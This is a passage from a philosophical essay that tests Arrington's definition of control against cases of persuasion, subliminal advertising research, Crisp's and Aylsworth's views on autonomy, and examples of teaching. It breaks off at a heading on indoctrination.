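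The amended condition should also require that C's contribution be intentional. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He planned to shake, but he didn't do it intentionally. The salesman didn't spill his coffee intentionally either. Some philosophers think that nobody will ever say in general terms what makes a causal route the right one, so this amendment may only shift the difficulty to explaining what "roughly" means.

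Still, many cases are clear enough. If the daughter had found the printout in her father's bag and sold the motorcycle out of fear, the details would have differed from his plan, but she would have acted from the fear he was counting on. The captor doesn't know which of his methods will succeed, so the clause should cover any method he was prepared to use.

The amendment would excuse some advertisers as well. Suppose a woman sees Mazda's commercial, notices that the boot would hold her golf clubs, and buys the car for that reason. Mazda wanted her to buy it because she associated it with power, but that association played no part in her decision.

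### Sharing the blame for a free act

Blomberg's main argument concerns whether C can be to blame for what P freely does. His example uses characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone.

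Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a movement of his body, of his finger in one and of his lips and tongue in the other. He makes the movement because he intends and foresees that it will lead to Mouzone's death, and it does so roughly as he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar is fully to blame too, since blame isn't a fixed quantity that two people must divide. The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers deny.

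One objection is that nothing can cause a free act. Blomberg thinks this is absurd given ordinary life, in which people ask for directions and get answers because they asked. Stringer's words can be a cause of what Omar does even if they don't make it inevitable.

Another objection is that the connection between Stringer's words and the death is too fragile. If Omar had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. Blomberg replies that blame depends on whether Stringer could foresee the result, and he could. This is a good reply about blame but a less convincing one about control, because Arrington's controller is supposed to guarantee the result, and a probability of 0.8 is not a guarantee. Blomberg imagines a Stringer who would shoot Mouzone himself if Omar failed to, but that would make the death more certain without making Omar's act any more certain.

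We can instead imagine that Stringer is set on having Omar do it. If the truth doesn't persuade Omar, Stringer will bring witnesses, then offer money, then find him a gun. Stringer then intends both the act and to supply anything else it might require. But if Omar acts on the truth as before, Stringer never uses the rest of his plan, so the rest of the plan makes no difference to Omar's freedom. Omar could still have resisted, and he passes Arrington's own test of free choice because he acts for a reason.

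So C can intend P's act, and intend to secure its conditions, while P acts freely. If that is enough for control, then control doesn't by itself violate anyone's autonomy, and it doesn't give P the excuse people often want from it. Omar, for example, can't escape blame by pointing out that Stringer meant him to do it.

Blomberg says, however, that Stringer would escape liability in every legal system he knows of, and that in Anglo-American law this is because Omar's free act breaks the connection between Stringer's act and the death. Blomberg allows that this may be sensible policy, because courts can't easily establish what Stringer foresaw.

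But Stringer could be guilty in the United States of instigating murder if he had lied to Omar, using fabricated evidence to blame Mouzone for a death that was really an accident. Blomberg thinks the lie would constrain Omar's autonomy in some sense and might make him less blameworthy. Whether he lied or told the truth, Stringer would intend that Omar kill Mouzone and would set out to give Omar the same belief. Arrington's conditions therefore can't distinguish between telling Omar the truth and deceiving him.

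## What can subliminal messages make people do?

Arrington illustrates subliminal advertising with two stories. In one, a New Jersey cinema flashed ice cream advertisements during its films, too briefly for the audience to notice, and "the concession stand did a landslide business". In the other, a New Orleans department store hid warnings against shoplifting in its background music and reported a dramatic drop in theft.

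If both stories are true, a business can change what people do without them knowing that anyone has tried. But Arrington gives no data for either. The shop story comes from a television programme called "Hard Choices", and in his only note on the subject he recommends two popular books by W. B. Key as "provocative discussions".

### The cinema and the shop

The best-known version of the cinema story comes from James Vicary, a market researcher. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he called a press conference on 12 September 1957 to announce an experiment from that summer. For six weeks he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" for three milliseconds every five seconds at people watching the film *Picnic* in Fort Lee, New Jersey. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) gives the duration as a three-thousandth of a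 second, about a ninth as long.

Vicary claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, but he wouldn't release his data. Rogers (1992) reports that Vicary told journalists the data were part of a patent application for his projector and had to stay secret. Rogers suspects that the decimal points helped make the figures sound true.

The story was soon discredited. According to the BBC News article *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, the cinema's manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had had no impact. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he hadn't done enough research to go public, and Ornes quotes him telling *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful". Even with a lot of data, he would have needed a careful comparison, since people buy more cold drinks in a hot week and more popcorn at a popular film.

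Arrington mentions ice cream, not popcorn, so he may have had an earlier report in mind. In 1958 a columnist in the *Spectator* noted that the story of split-second advertisements in Packard's book came from the *Sunday Times*. When Packard asked that newspaper for more information, it told him its sources were "unwilling to come any further into the open". The columnist wondered whether everyone had been hoaxed.

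The New Orleans store probably used a device invented by Hal Becker, whose company was in nearby Metairie. Time's *Messages that manipulate* describes it as a sound mixer that repeated "I am honest. I will not steal" under bland music 9,000 times an hour. About fifty US and Canadian department stores had installed one. An unnamed East Coast chain was "said to have" cut thefts by 37% over nine months, saving $600,000.

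This is weak evidence too. *Time* doesn't compare the chain with similar shops that had no device. The chain presumably bought the device because it was worried about theft, so it may also have watched its customers and staff more closely during those nine months. Shops also can't count thefts directly, because they don't see most of them. Conner (1985), in *Midwest Research Report on Subliminal Messages in Retail Stores*, still recommended that shops try such messages, citing "their probable effectiveness".

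In a controlled 1991 experiment that Scientific American describes, 237 people used commercial self-help tapes with hidden spoken messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem. The experimenters had switched the labels on some of the tapes. The hidden messages had no effect of their own, but many listeners believed they had improved in whatever way the label promised.

### Three ways to be unaware of an influence

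Arrington says the store masked its messages so that nobody could consciously hear them, whereas Time describes the words from Becker's device as "barely audible". If shoppers could just make out the words, the messages weren't strictly subliminal. People often use "subliminal" loosely, for at least three different situations:

- **Someone doesn't perceive the stimulus.** Vicary's audience supposedly never saw the word "popcorn".
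- **Someone perceives the stimulus but doesn't notice that it is influencing them.** A woman hears French music in a supermarket and picks up a French wine, without connecting the two.
- **Someone doesn't understand how an association works on them.** Leo, the Mazda buyer, sees the commercial and knows that it is meant to sell him a car. He may not realise that he now links the car with power, or that this is why he wants it.

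Most advertising resembles the music or the Mazda commercial, since companies usually pay for people to see and hear their advertisements. So Packard could still be right that advertising influences people in ways they don't recognise, even if unseen words had no effect. The success of an ordinary commercial is also no evidence that unseen words work.

In a famous 1996 experiment, the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues had students unscramble sentences that contained words associated with old age. They reported that these students then walked down a corridor more slowly than others. People often cite the experiment alongside subliminal research, but the students could read every word and were unaware only that the words might affect how they walked. Psychologists call this kind of effect priming, because exposure to one thing prepares a person to respond in a certain way to the next.

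Research on this kind of priming has a poor record. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned researchers in the field that "a train wreck" was approaching. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* reported in 2019 that many of the best-known findings had failed. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that the studies of priming with words about old age published by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large positive one. Large preregistered studies since 2012 have failed to reproduce the effect.

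This is also a reason to be careful with small studies of unseen stimuli, especially if journals were less likely to publish the ones that found no effect. It doesn't refute that research, which uses different methods.

### Can people come to like something without knowing why?

Some psychologists thought the exposure of Vicary had made people too sceptical. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999), in *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, argued that unseen stimuli can affect people's attitudes, preferences and even behaviour.

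Jon Krosnick and colleagues published one experiment of this kind in 1992. They showed people nine slides of a stranger going about her day. Just before each slide they flashed a photograph, pleasant for half the participants and unpleasant for the others. Those who got the pleasant photographs liked the stranger more. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, in which something neutral becomes more or less likeable because it appears with something good or bad.

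Unseen words may also affect ratings of politicians. *RATS, we should have used clinton* (2008) describes an online experiment in which people rated an unknown politician more negatively after a subliminal flash of the word "RATS". But they had no previous opinion of him to overcome, and giving a low rating is much easier than changing how you vote.

Later attempts at conditioning without awareness largely failed to change what people liked, according to *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022). The experiments it summarises stopped people from consciously taking in the pairing, for example by showing it very briefly or away from the centre of their vision.

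Defenders of unaware conditioning often cite a different procedure, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play a security guard, watching a stream of words and pictures and pressing a key whenever a particular Pokémon character appears. Another Pokémon always appears next to pleasant words and images, and a third next to unpleasant ones. Afterwards the participants say which characters they prefer and whether they noticed anything systematic. Everything is shown visibly, so the procedure tests whether the pairings can change people's preferences without their noticing the pattern.

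In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure in twelve laboratories with 1,478 people, showing each picture for a second and a half. They first excluded only people who correctly described both pairings, which was Olson and Fazio's rule for deciding who had noticed them. The remaining participants preferred the Pokémon paired with pleasant items by 0.12 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 leaned towards it, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

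Under three other rules, which excluded more people, the effect fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. The researchers couldn't distinguish these results from zero or from the original 0.12. Olson and Fazio regarded the replication as a success, while some of its co-authors thought it was evidence against unaware conditioning.

Kurdi and colleagues then reanalysed the data. Under the original rule, someone who had noticed only one of the two pairings counted as unaware. When they separated these partly aware people from those who had noticed nothing, they found that the apparent effect on unaware people came from the partly aware group.

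People who had noticed the pairing showed a larger effect in Moran and colleagues' data, between 0.24 and 0.37 depending on the rule for deciding who had noticed. Noticing a pairing may make it work better, or people may remember a pairing more easily when it matches what they already like. Either way, an advertiser has little reason to hide the attractive people in a car commercial, since viewers can notice them and still not understand why they want the car.

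### Does brand priming work only on people with the need?

Experiments on drinks come closest to what Vicary claimed. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) reported that unseen words related to thirst affected people who were already thirsty. In one study the words changed their behaviour, and in another they made an advertisement aimed at thirst more persuasive.

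In 2006, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed either "Lipton Ice" or the meaningless "Npeic Tol" 25 times while participants did a visual task on a computer. The participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. According to Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010), the hidden brand name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

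Even this successful result is much more modest than Vicary's. The participants had to choose between two drinks, so the experiment couldn't show that the flashes would make anyone buy a drink they would otherwise have gone without. At most, the flashes influenced which drink a thirsty person chose.

In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) looked for the same effect in conditions closer to ordinary shopping. Priming a less popular brand made thirsty people more inclined to buy it, and a second study found an effect on thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop. When a third study added a fifteen-minute delay between the priming and the choice, the effect disappeared. People who see a commercial at home usually wait much longer than that before going shopping.

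A warning may also weaken the effect. The British Psychological Society describes a 2013 study by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues which suggests that people can resist subliminal advertising when they are on their guard. The Society adds that the link between the warning and the choice was obvious in the experiment, so a general warning might do less in ordinary life.

Not everyone has been able to reproduce the basic effect. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge first tested 230 people, some of them thirsty, and found hints that a hidden drink brand influenced their decisions. A second experiment tried to make all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have given the best chance of detecting the effect if brand priming depends on thirst. The hidden brand name had no effect on what they chose.

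*Who does Red Bull give wings to?* reports an online experiment that found an effect without separating thirsty people from the rest. Participants shown a hidden "Red Bull" rated their desire for the drink at 3.41 on average, compared with 2.57 for those shown scrambled letters. But the difference was only just statistically significant. Participants used their own computers, so the experimenters couldn't control exactly how long the words stayed on the screen. The experimenters excluded the few people who reported seeing the name, but others may have glimpsed it without saying so.

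There is no good evidence that an unseen message can make someone buy a thing they have no use for. There is some evidence that it can push a thirsty person towards a particular drink for a few minutes, but the effect is fragile and a direct replication attempt failed. The finding that thirst matters is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing groups within experiments whose main effect is in doubt.

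Thirst may matter even when the stimulus is visible and unrelated to drinking. In an experiment reported in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, pictures of emotional faces affected how much people drank, depending on how thirsty they were. Whether the faces were subliminal made no difference. *In Visceral Control* (2025) reports something similar for hunger. The colour orange influenced hungry people's choices when the products were food, but not otherwise.

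Arrington guessed at a rule like this when he imagined how someone might defend subliminal advertising. He supposed that a hidden message can make people buy something only if it appeals to a desire they already have. The drink experiments mostly fit his guess, and they matter for his third condition because the message depends on a need that comes from the participants, not the experimenters.

Veltkamp and colleagues looked for an exception by flashing words about drinking together with pleasant words. They reported that this made people more motivated to drink even when their bodies didn't need water. If that is right, a hidden message can sometimes create the motivation itself. But their method was conditioning with unseen stimuli, and the experiments that Kurdi and colleagues review make it doubtful that such conditioning works at all.

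## Why does the account struggle with subliminal association?

Suppose a drinks company inserts an image into a film, showing a bottle of its lemonade next to a swimmer diving into a cold lake. The image appears too briefly for anyone to notice. Nina, who is already thirsty, watches the film and buys the lemonade at the interval. Without the image she would have bought water. She thinks she just fancied a lemonade.

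The experiments on hidden brand names give little reason to expect this to work often. But if it did work on Nina, many people would say that the company had controlled her, or at least done something to her that an ordinary advertisement doesn't. Arrington's three conditions should be able to explain the difference.

### One thirsty viewer

A company may not be able to intend one particular sale among thousands, so suppose it holds a test screening for Nina alone. It intends her to buy the lemonade, which meets the first condition. The image then leads her to buy it in the way the company planned, which meets the second. Whether the account counts this as manipulation depends on the third condition, that the controller intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of the act hold.

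On the strict reading, the company doesn't control Nina, because it set out to make her associate lemonade with relief, but not to make her thirsty or put money in her purse. On the any-contingency reading, the company controls her only if it intended to make her thirsty should she arrive with no wish to drink. We can assume it had no such plan and would have tried again another evening, so it doesn't control her on this reading either.

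On the remaining-conditions reading, it does, because the company intended to supply the link, which was the only condition Nina lacked. She already had the thirst, the money and a kiosk that sold lemonade.

This answer seems right for the original example but not for a variation of it. Suppose the company puts the same picture on a large poster beside the kiosk. Nina looks at it, thinks how refreshing a lemonade would be, and buys one. As before, she had everything except the link, and the company supplied it.

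| Reading of the third condition | Hidden image | Visible poster |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not control | Not control |
| Remaining-conditions | Control | Control |
| Any-contingency | Not control | Not control |

None of the readings distinguishes the hidden image from the poster, because two of Arrington's conditions concern the company's intentions and the other concerns their effect. The conditions ignore what Nina can notice or think about, but whether she has a complaint seems to depend on it. When she looks at the poster, she can ask herself whether lemonade is more refreshing than water, or remember that sugary drinks leave her thirstier. She can't question a link in this way if she doesn't know she has made it.

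The account can even rank cases in the wrong order. Suppose the cinema oversalts its popcorn to sell more drinks. This creates a thirst, and Arrington concedes that advertisers control people to the extent that they intentionally mould their basic desires. By that standard, oversalting the popcorn is closer to control than showing the hidden image, which only uses a thirst Nina already has. But she can taste the salt, knows why she is thirsty, and can ask for water, so I suspect most people would prefer the salt to the hidden image.

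Arrington could try treating Nina's decision as a further necessary condition, as he could with Leo and the Mazda. He might say that the company leaves the decision to her when it puts up a poster but not when it hides an image. But in both cases Nina stands at the same kiosk and could ask for water. If what matters is how reliably the influence produces a sale, the poster may well be worse, since hidden images seem to have weak effects at best.

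### Arrington's benevolent subconscious

Arrington never applies his three conditions to subliminal advertising. He discusses it under two other questions, whether the buyer's desire is autonomous and whether her choice is free. His answer to both depends on whether her subconscious desires conflict with her conscious ones.

Arrington sees no reason to expect a subconscious desire stirred up by a hidden message to conflict with what a person consciously wants. If the two did conflict, she might buy something she consciously doesn't want, then disown both the purchase and the desire behind it. Arrington cites the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith's distinction between a malign and a benign subconscious mind, and suggests that his own may be "cooperative and benign". Nina is perfectly content to want a lemonade and doesn't disown the desire, so by this standard it is her own.

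Arrington says much the same about free choice. If an advertisement activates someone's subconscious desires and gets them to do what their reasoning self disapproves of, they act compulsively. But he thinks most of us have a "benevolent subconsciousness" that doesn't overwhelm our reasons for acting. His example of a clear violation is a subliminal technique that drives everyone to buy Lear jets and leaves them no money for food. He accepts that this is possible, but denies that it is "an inherent result" of subliminal advertising.

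He is probably right that hidden messages are too weak to sell jets. But the strength of an influence is only one thing to worry about. If an accountant takes a pound a month from a client who will never miss it, the client can still object. Similarly, Nina has a complaint even if the lemonade didn't ruin her and she enjoyed it.

Nina passes Arrington's test of free choice, because a good reason to act otherwise would have changed what she did. If she had remembered the bottle of water in her bag, for example, she would have drunk that. This is a problem for the test, because she might also think that a hidden image's influence on her wish for lemonade is a good reason not to buy it, and the company has made sure that she doesn't know about the image. Arrington counts her as free because of what she would do with information that the company's method depends on her not having.

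He comes close to naming the problem himself when he imagines a defence of subliminal advertising. Such advertising, he says, would present products directly to the id, "bypassing the pesky reality principle of the ego". His tone is playful, but a critic would object precisely because the advertising bypasses people's judgement.

Defenders of ordinary advertising have a better reply than the appeal to a benevolent subconscious. Aylsworth's encyclopedia entry *Autonomy and Advertising* reports their argument that most people know when they are seeing an advertisement and can make rational judgements about the desires it influences. This reply works fairly well for the poster but not for the hidden image, because Nina doesn't know she has seen an advertisement.

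### Crisp's reply

Crisp thinks this lack of knowledge is central. He argues that persuasive advertising manipulates consumers without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that it removes the possibility of decision, which autonomy requires. He calls advertising "persuasive" when it works by suggestion or repetition rather than by giving information, and he regards subliminal suggestion as its most extreme form.

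Crisp's main example is the New Jersey cinema story, which he takes at face value. Nobody prevented the customers from buying ice cream or forced it on them, so they had free action. But Crisp thinks they lacked free will, because they hadn't genuinely decided whether to buy it and the advertiser had, in effect, decided for them. The story is almost certainly false, but his argument only requires that such a technique be possible.

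Crisp also uses Arrington's own test of autonomous desire against him. He says that many of us have a second-order desire not to be secretly manipulated "for no good reason", and that any desire produced by hidden manipulation conflicts with it, however pleasant that desire is. Arrington had cited the fact that he keeps buying the same products as evidence that he accepts his desires, but Crisp replies that people would do the same if the manipulation had worked extremely well.

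Crisp accepts some influences that people fail to notice. A good actor, for example, affects the audience through body language they don't consciously register. The audience accepts this as part of being entertained, and can still judge the quality of the acting. Crisp sees no loss of autonomy here, which is why he includes the words "for no good reason".

Crisp's claim that the possibility of decision disappears seems too strong for Nina. She looked at the drinks, knew what she could afford and picked one. An unconscious influence affected her choice, but Crisp accepts that such influences affect his own. He can't explain why he likes the colour and style of the jacket he buys in a sale, and he doesn't think this makes buying it less autonomous. So a person can make a decision without knowing everything that caused it. Nina's case differs because somebody else introduced the cause, in a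 way she hadn't agreed to. That gives her good reason to be angry with the company, but it doesn't show that she made no decision.

The argument from second-order desires has a similar gap. You can resent the way a desire began without wanting to be rid of it. A woman may be annoyed to learn that her mother secretly arranged the dinner where she met her husband, but this doesn't mean she wishes she didn't love him. Nina might likewise complain to the company and still want her lemonade.

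Crisp expects that the New Jersey customers would have kept craving ice cream after learning about the subliminal messages, but would no longer have accepted the craving as their own. He may underestimate how much knowing about the influence can weaken it. Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues (2013), in *Warning*, found that a warning reduced the effect of a subliminal brand name even when it came after the name had been flashed.

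He also considers people who say they don't mind being manipulated. He replies that they may lack the second-order desire, but perhaps they ought to have it, and its absence may itself be evidence of "profound manipulation". This could be true of some people, but if he takes shoppers' objections as support for his argument and any lack of objection as a result of manipulation, it is hard to see what a shopper could say that would count against him.

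It is unclear whether Nina is controlled under Crisp's own definition. On his view, C controls P by causing P to act for reasons that P could not accept as good. But quenching her thirst is a good reason for Nina to buy a drink, and the image linked the lemonade with quenching thirst. If she learned how the image had influenced her, she could accept the reason and reject only how she came by it. Crisp might answer that thirst explains why she wanted a drink but not why she chose lemonade over water, and that the image gave her no good reason for that choice. This is plausible, but then whether she was controlled depends on whether we describe her action as buying a drink or as choosing lemonade over water.

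The definition works better where the association is irrelevant to the product. In *A World without Advertising?*, a later post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Crisp uses the example of after-shave. A man can sensibly choose one for its smell, its price or its healing properties, but not because advertisements showing a surfer have linked it in his mind with excitement. He sees the advertisements consciously, but if someone made the link clear to him, he could not accept it as relevant.

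So Crisp's complaint covers a vast amount of advertising that people consciously see, as well as hidden stimuli. It could also cover the poster, if Nina doesn't realise why the swimmer is there. He avoids the awkward result that only invisible advertising is objectionable, but he has to explain why other emotional appeals are acceptable. A reader of the blog asked about televised charity appeals, with their sad pictures and music. Crisp answered that viewers may be more aware that someone is about to play on their emotions, and that giving non-autonomously is better than not giving at all.

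### Would she object if she knew?

Aylsworth agrees with Crisp about the cinema but thinks Crisp's argument condemns too much. He imagines Samantha, who has tried everything to give up smoking and finally goes to a hypnotist. The hypnotist gets her to stop by exploiting some unconscious fear or desire. She couldn't have weighed that fear or desire as a reason, and it may even have involved an irrational belief. Aylsworth still finds it implausible that the hypnotist undermined her autonomy, because she chose to have her behaviour changed in this way.

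He therefore replaces the Frankfurt-style test, on which a desire is autonomous if the person's second-order desires support it, with John Christman's historical account. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Nothing may inhibit her self-reflection, which must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. These last requirements exclude brainwashed cult members, and probably young children, without demanding perfect rationality.

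Aylsworth illustrates the difference with two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of viewpoints, but he sticks to a few partisan outlets. He has an unconscious desire for sex appeal, so the site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest reading more widely will make him attractive. He starts reading more widely and believes he simply enjoys the articles.

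On Crisp's view, as Aylsworth reads it, both sites violate autonomy because neither Maya nor Ricardo can assess what is influencing them. On Christman's account, Maya's new desires are not autonomous because she would have resisted if she had seen what the sites were doing. Ricardo might not have resisted, since the site was helping him do what he had said he wanted.

Aylsworth goes further and argues that manipulation can sometimes make a person more autonomous. In a second version of Samantha's story, she tells a social media site that she wants to stop smoking but can't find the motivation. The site works out that she unconsciously cares about her social status, and shows her advertisements that link smoking with low status. She buys nicotine patches and quits. Aylsworth says Samantha is arguably more autonomous than before, because she has got rid of an alien desire, one that moved her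 but wasn't really her own.

He claims only that some people could accept some manipulation towards a result they want, not that wanting the result is enough. He would be happy for an exercise app to manipulate him with reminders of how many days in a row he has trained, but not for someone to threaten him with violence if he skipped a day. He would also have to ask where his desire to exercise came from, since he might have absorbed an unhealthy ideal of how his body should look. And he accepts that Ricardo might be appalled to learn how the site had used his desire for sex appeal.

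Samantha's visit to the hypnotist is the most convincing of these examples, because she gave permission beforehand. Ricardo only answered a questionnaire about news. He never invited anyone to work on his insecurities, so the site had to guess whether he would mind. Crisp says that you wouldn't hand your life over to somebody even if he could prove that he would run it better than you do. A site that changes people's desires based on what they would probably accept comes fairly close to taking over their lives without asking.

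Most existing manipulative advertising is still wrong on Aylsworth's view, because few people would accept an advertiser's wish for profit as a good reason to alter their desires. He thinks the cinema audience would have rejected their desire for popcorn if they had known where it came from, and Nina would presumably reject her desire for lemonade too. If she would be happy with how the poster influenced her, his view distinguishes the two cases, which Arrington's conditions could not do.

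But Arrington can't simply add Aylsworth's test to his definition. Suppose the company also shows its film to Nina's brother, who thinks hidden advertisements are funny and wouldn't mind if one had worked on him. The company has the same intention towards both of them and uses the same image with the same result. By Aylsworth's test, the company's influence violates Nina's autonomy but not her brother's. A definition based only on what C intends and brings about can't distinguish the two cases.

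### Treating the hidden link as a created desire

Arrington distinguishes moulding people's desires from appealing to them. A defender of his approach could add that an advertiser appeals to a desire only when the person can see how the product would satisfy it. Nina connects the lemonade to her thirst herself when she sees the poster, but the hidden image gives her no chance to do so. The defender would then say that the hidden image gives her a new desire, so the company should count as controlling her.

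The fact that Nina was already thirsty does not excuse the use of the image. Her thirst explains why she wanted a drink, but without the image she would have drunk water.

However, Nina didn't want a lemonade before she saw the poster either. If creating a desire for a product is control, the company also controls her through the poster. The defender has to insist that only hidden links count as control. But then the company is guilty because it hid the link, and calling the link a new desire doesn't help explain its guilt.

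The image may not create a desire at all. The philosopher Robert Noggle describes "quasi-beliefs", which can move people to act as beliefs do, but which people can't discover by introspection and wouldn't assert even to themselves. Nina may have picked up a quasi-belief that lemonade will relieve her thirst better than water. If so, the company changed her view of how to get what she already wanted. Arrington would be right that the company appealed to an existing desire, but Nina would still have been unable to examine the view it gave her.

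The New Orleans department store is also a problem for this repair. If its hidden warnings worked, they presumably worked through shoplifters' consciences or their existing fear of getting caught. The store didn't need to give anyone a new desire, and it got people to refrain from stealing, not to buy anything. Under this repair, the store would not be controlling them, even though its method was as hidden as the lemonade company's.

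Creating a desire is also often harmless. If you give a friend her first taste of mango, hoping she will start buying mangoes, you intend to create a desire and may well succeed, but she has nothing to complain about, because she can taste the mango and make up her own mind.

### Requiring C to hide the influence

A more direct repair is to add a fourth condition, that C intends P not to notice the influence. Under this condition and the remaining-conditions reading, the company controls Nina when it hides the image but not when it puts up the poster, and the department store controls its shoplifters. The woman who asks for the salt no longer controls the man who passes it, and a shop that announces a sale doesn't control the people who come. The definition is still about the controller's intentions, as Arrington wanted.

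But the robber who threatens Valerie wants her to notice his influence, since it won't work otherwise, and he is one of the clearest examples of control. So the fourth condition can't be part of a general definition of control. Arrington could use it to define manipulation and leave his definition of control unchanged, but he would then have to stop treating the two as the same thing. His original account of control would also still have the same trouble with the third condition.

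The fourth condition's scope also depends on what P is supposed not to notice. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) discuss a definition on which a subliminal technique aims to influence someone's behaviour with a stimulus that the person remains unaware of, but they reject it as too narrow. If the fourth condition means that C intends P not to notice the stimulus, it covers the hidden image but not the after-shave advertisement, which the company wants people to see. If it means that C intends P not to notice how the influence works, it covers the advertisement. But it may then also cover Crisp's actor, and a man who wears cologne on a date and would rather his companion didn't think about why she finds him attractive.

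Even the narrow version covers some influences that seem harmless. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car's seat and seatbelt used subliminal vibrations to convey how much energy the car was using. The data suggested that people drove more economically, including those who said they hadn't been aware of the vibrations. Such a system is meant to inform drivers without taking their attention off the road, so its designers do intend the vibrations to go unnoticed. But if a woman buys a car because it has this feature, it would be odd to say that the manufacturer controls her driving. Asking whether she accepts the process, as Aylsworth does, gives a much better answer.

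The fourth condition excludes some cases it should include. Suppose a second company uses the same brief image as the first, but only because a longer one would spoil the film. It doesn't care whether anyone notices. The company doesn't meet the condition because it doesn't intend Nina to remain unaware, but she is no better able to notice or assess the link than she was in the first case.

Or suppose the first company displays a notice at the entrance saying that the film contains hidden images of its lemonade. The company can now say that it isn't trying to keep the influence secret. Nina knows that the images may influence her, but when she wants a lemonade, she can't tell whether they are responsible. The warning may help her resist, but Bermúdez and colleagues point out that people who know about an influence can still be affected by it.

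A condition that Nina is in no position to notice or assess the link would cover both companies. But that condition concerns Nina rather than the controller's intentions, so adopting it would mean giving up the idea that control is a matter of those intentions and their effects.

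## Can the account tell manipulation from teaching?

Arrington thinks his third condition explains why a brainwasher controls people and a good teacher doesn't. The brainwasher arranges everything needed to produce a belief. Arrington says teachers "of liberal persuasion" offer information that students "may absorb if they wish", so what students learn also depends on their own interests and inclinations.

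His definition is about acts, but he applies it to beliefs without comment. To test his claim, we can let A stand either for coming to believe something or for something a pupil learns to do, such as reading a page aloud.

### Three teachers

Martin lectures on the French Revolution to two hundred first-year students. He explains the events clearly and takes questions. Some students listen while others shop online, and he thinks that is up to them. He would like them all to learn something, but he has no plan to make the uninterested ones interested. He doesn't control his students on any of the three readings, and he is the kind of teacher Arrington seems to have in mind.

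Grace teaches an evening class in astronomy, and her students want to know why the moon has phases. She holds a ball in front of a lamp in a dark room and turns slowly round, so that they see a crescent grow into a full disc. They come to believe that the phases depend on how much of the moon's sunlit half we can see. They were already curious and able to follow, and lacked only the explanation, which she set out to supply. So on the remaining-conditions reading, Grace controls what they believe.

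She doesn't on the strict reading, because she didn't supply their curiosity. She doesn't on the any-contingency reading either, because she had no plan to create curiosity in someone who came in only to get out of the rain.

Arrington might reply that Grace's students absorb the explanation only if they wish. A similar reply had some force for Leo, who could see the Mazda commercial and still decide against the car. But people can't usually decide what to believe as Leo could decide what to buy. Once a student has watched the ball go through its phases, she can hardly choose to keep believing that the earth's shadow causes the moon's phases. Her wishes affected whether she came and whether she paid attention, but Grace could count on both before she picked up the ball.

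Joan teaches five-year-olds and is determined that each of them will read a simple story aloud by the summer. She finds books about diggers for a boy who cares about nothing else, hands out stickers, runs extra practice at lunchtime and brings cereal for a girl who comes to school hungry. If something else is missing, she will try to supply that too. Joan controls her pupils on both the remaining-conditions reading and the any-contingency reading. She fits Arrington's description of someone who guarantees a result better than almost any advertiser does. She doesn't control them on the strict reading, because she didn't give them their eyesight or their language, but the brainwasher doesn't control his prisoner on that reading either.

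Arrington offered the third condition as the difference between brainwashing and teaching. If Joan meets it as fully as the brainwasher does, the difference must lie somewhere else. This is so even if Joan controls her pupils only in a harmless sense, like a parent who sits with her son until he finishes his homework. It would also be strange if teachers had to care less about whether their pupils learn in order to avoid controlling them.

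The table compares the three teachers with the drinks company that showed thirsty Nina a hidden image of its lemonade.

| Reading of the third condition | Martin | Grace | Joan | Drinks company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not control | Not control | Not control | Not control |
| Remaining-conditions | Not control | Control | Control | Control |
| Any-contingency | Not control | Not control | Control | Not control |

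Arrington can't get both Grace and the drinks company right. If he adopts the remaining-conditions reading, the company controls Nina, but Grace also controls her students. If he adopts either of the other readings, Grace doesn't control her students, but the company doesn't control Nina either.

Grace and the company each find someone who has everything except one link, and supply that link on purpose. The third condition can't separate the two cases, because it concerns how many of the necessary conditions C means to supply, and Grace and the company supply the same share. But Grace's students can look at the ball and ask whether it is a fair model of the moon, while Nina doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

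### The dispute over indoctrination

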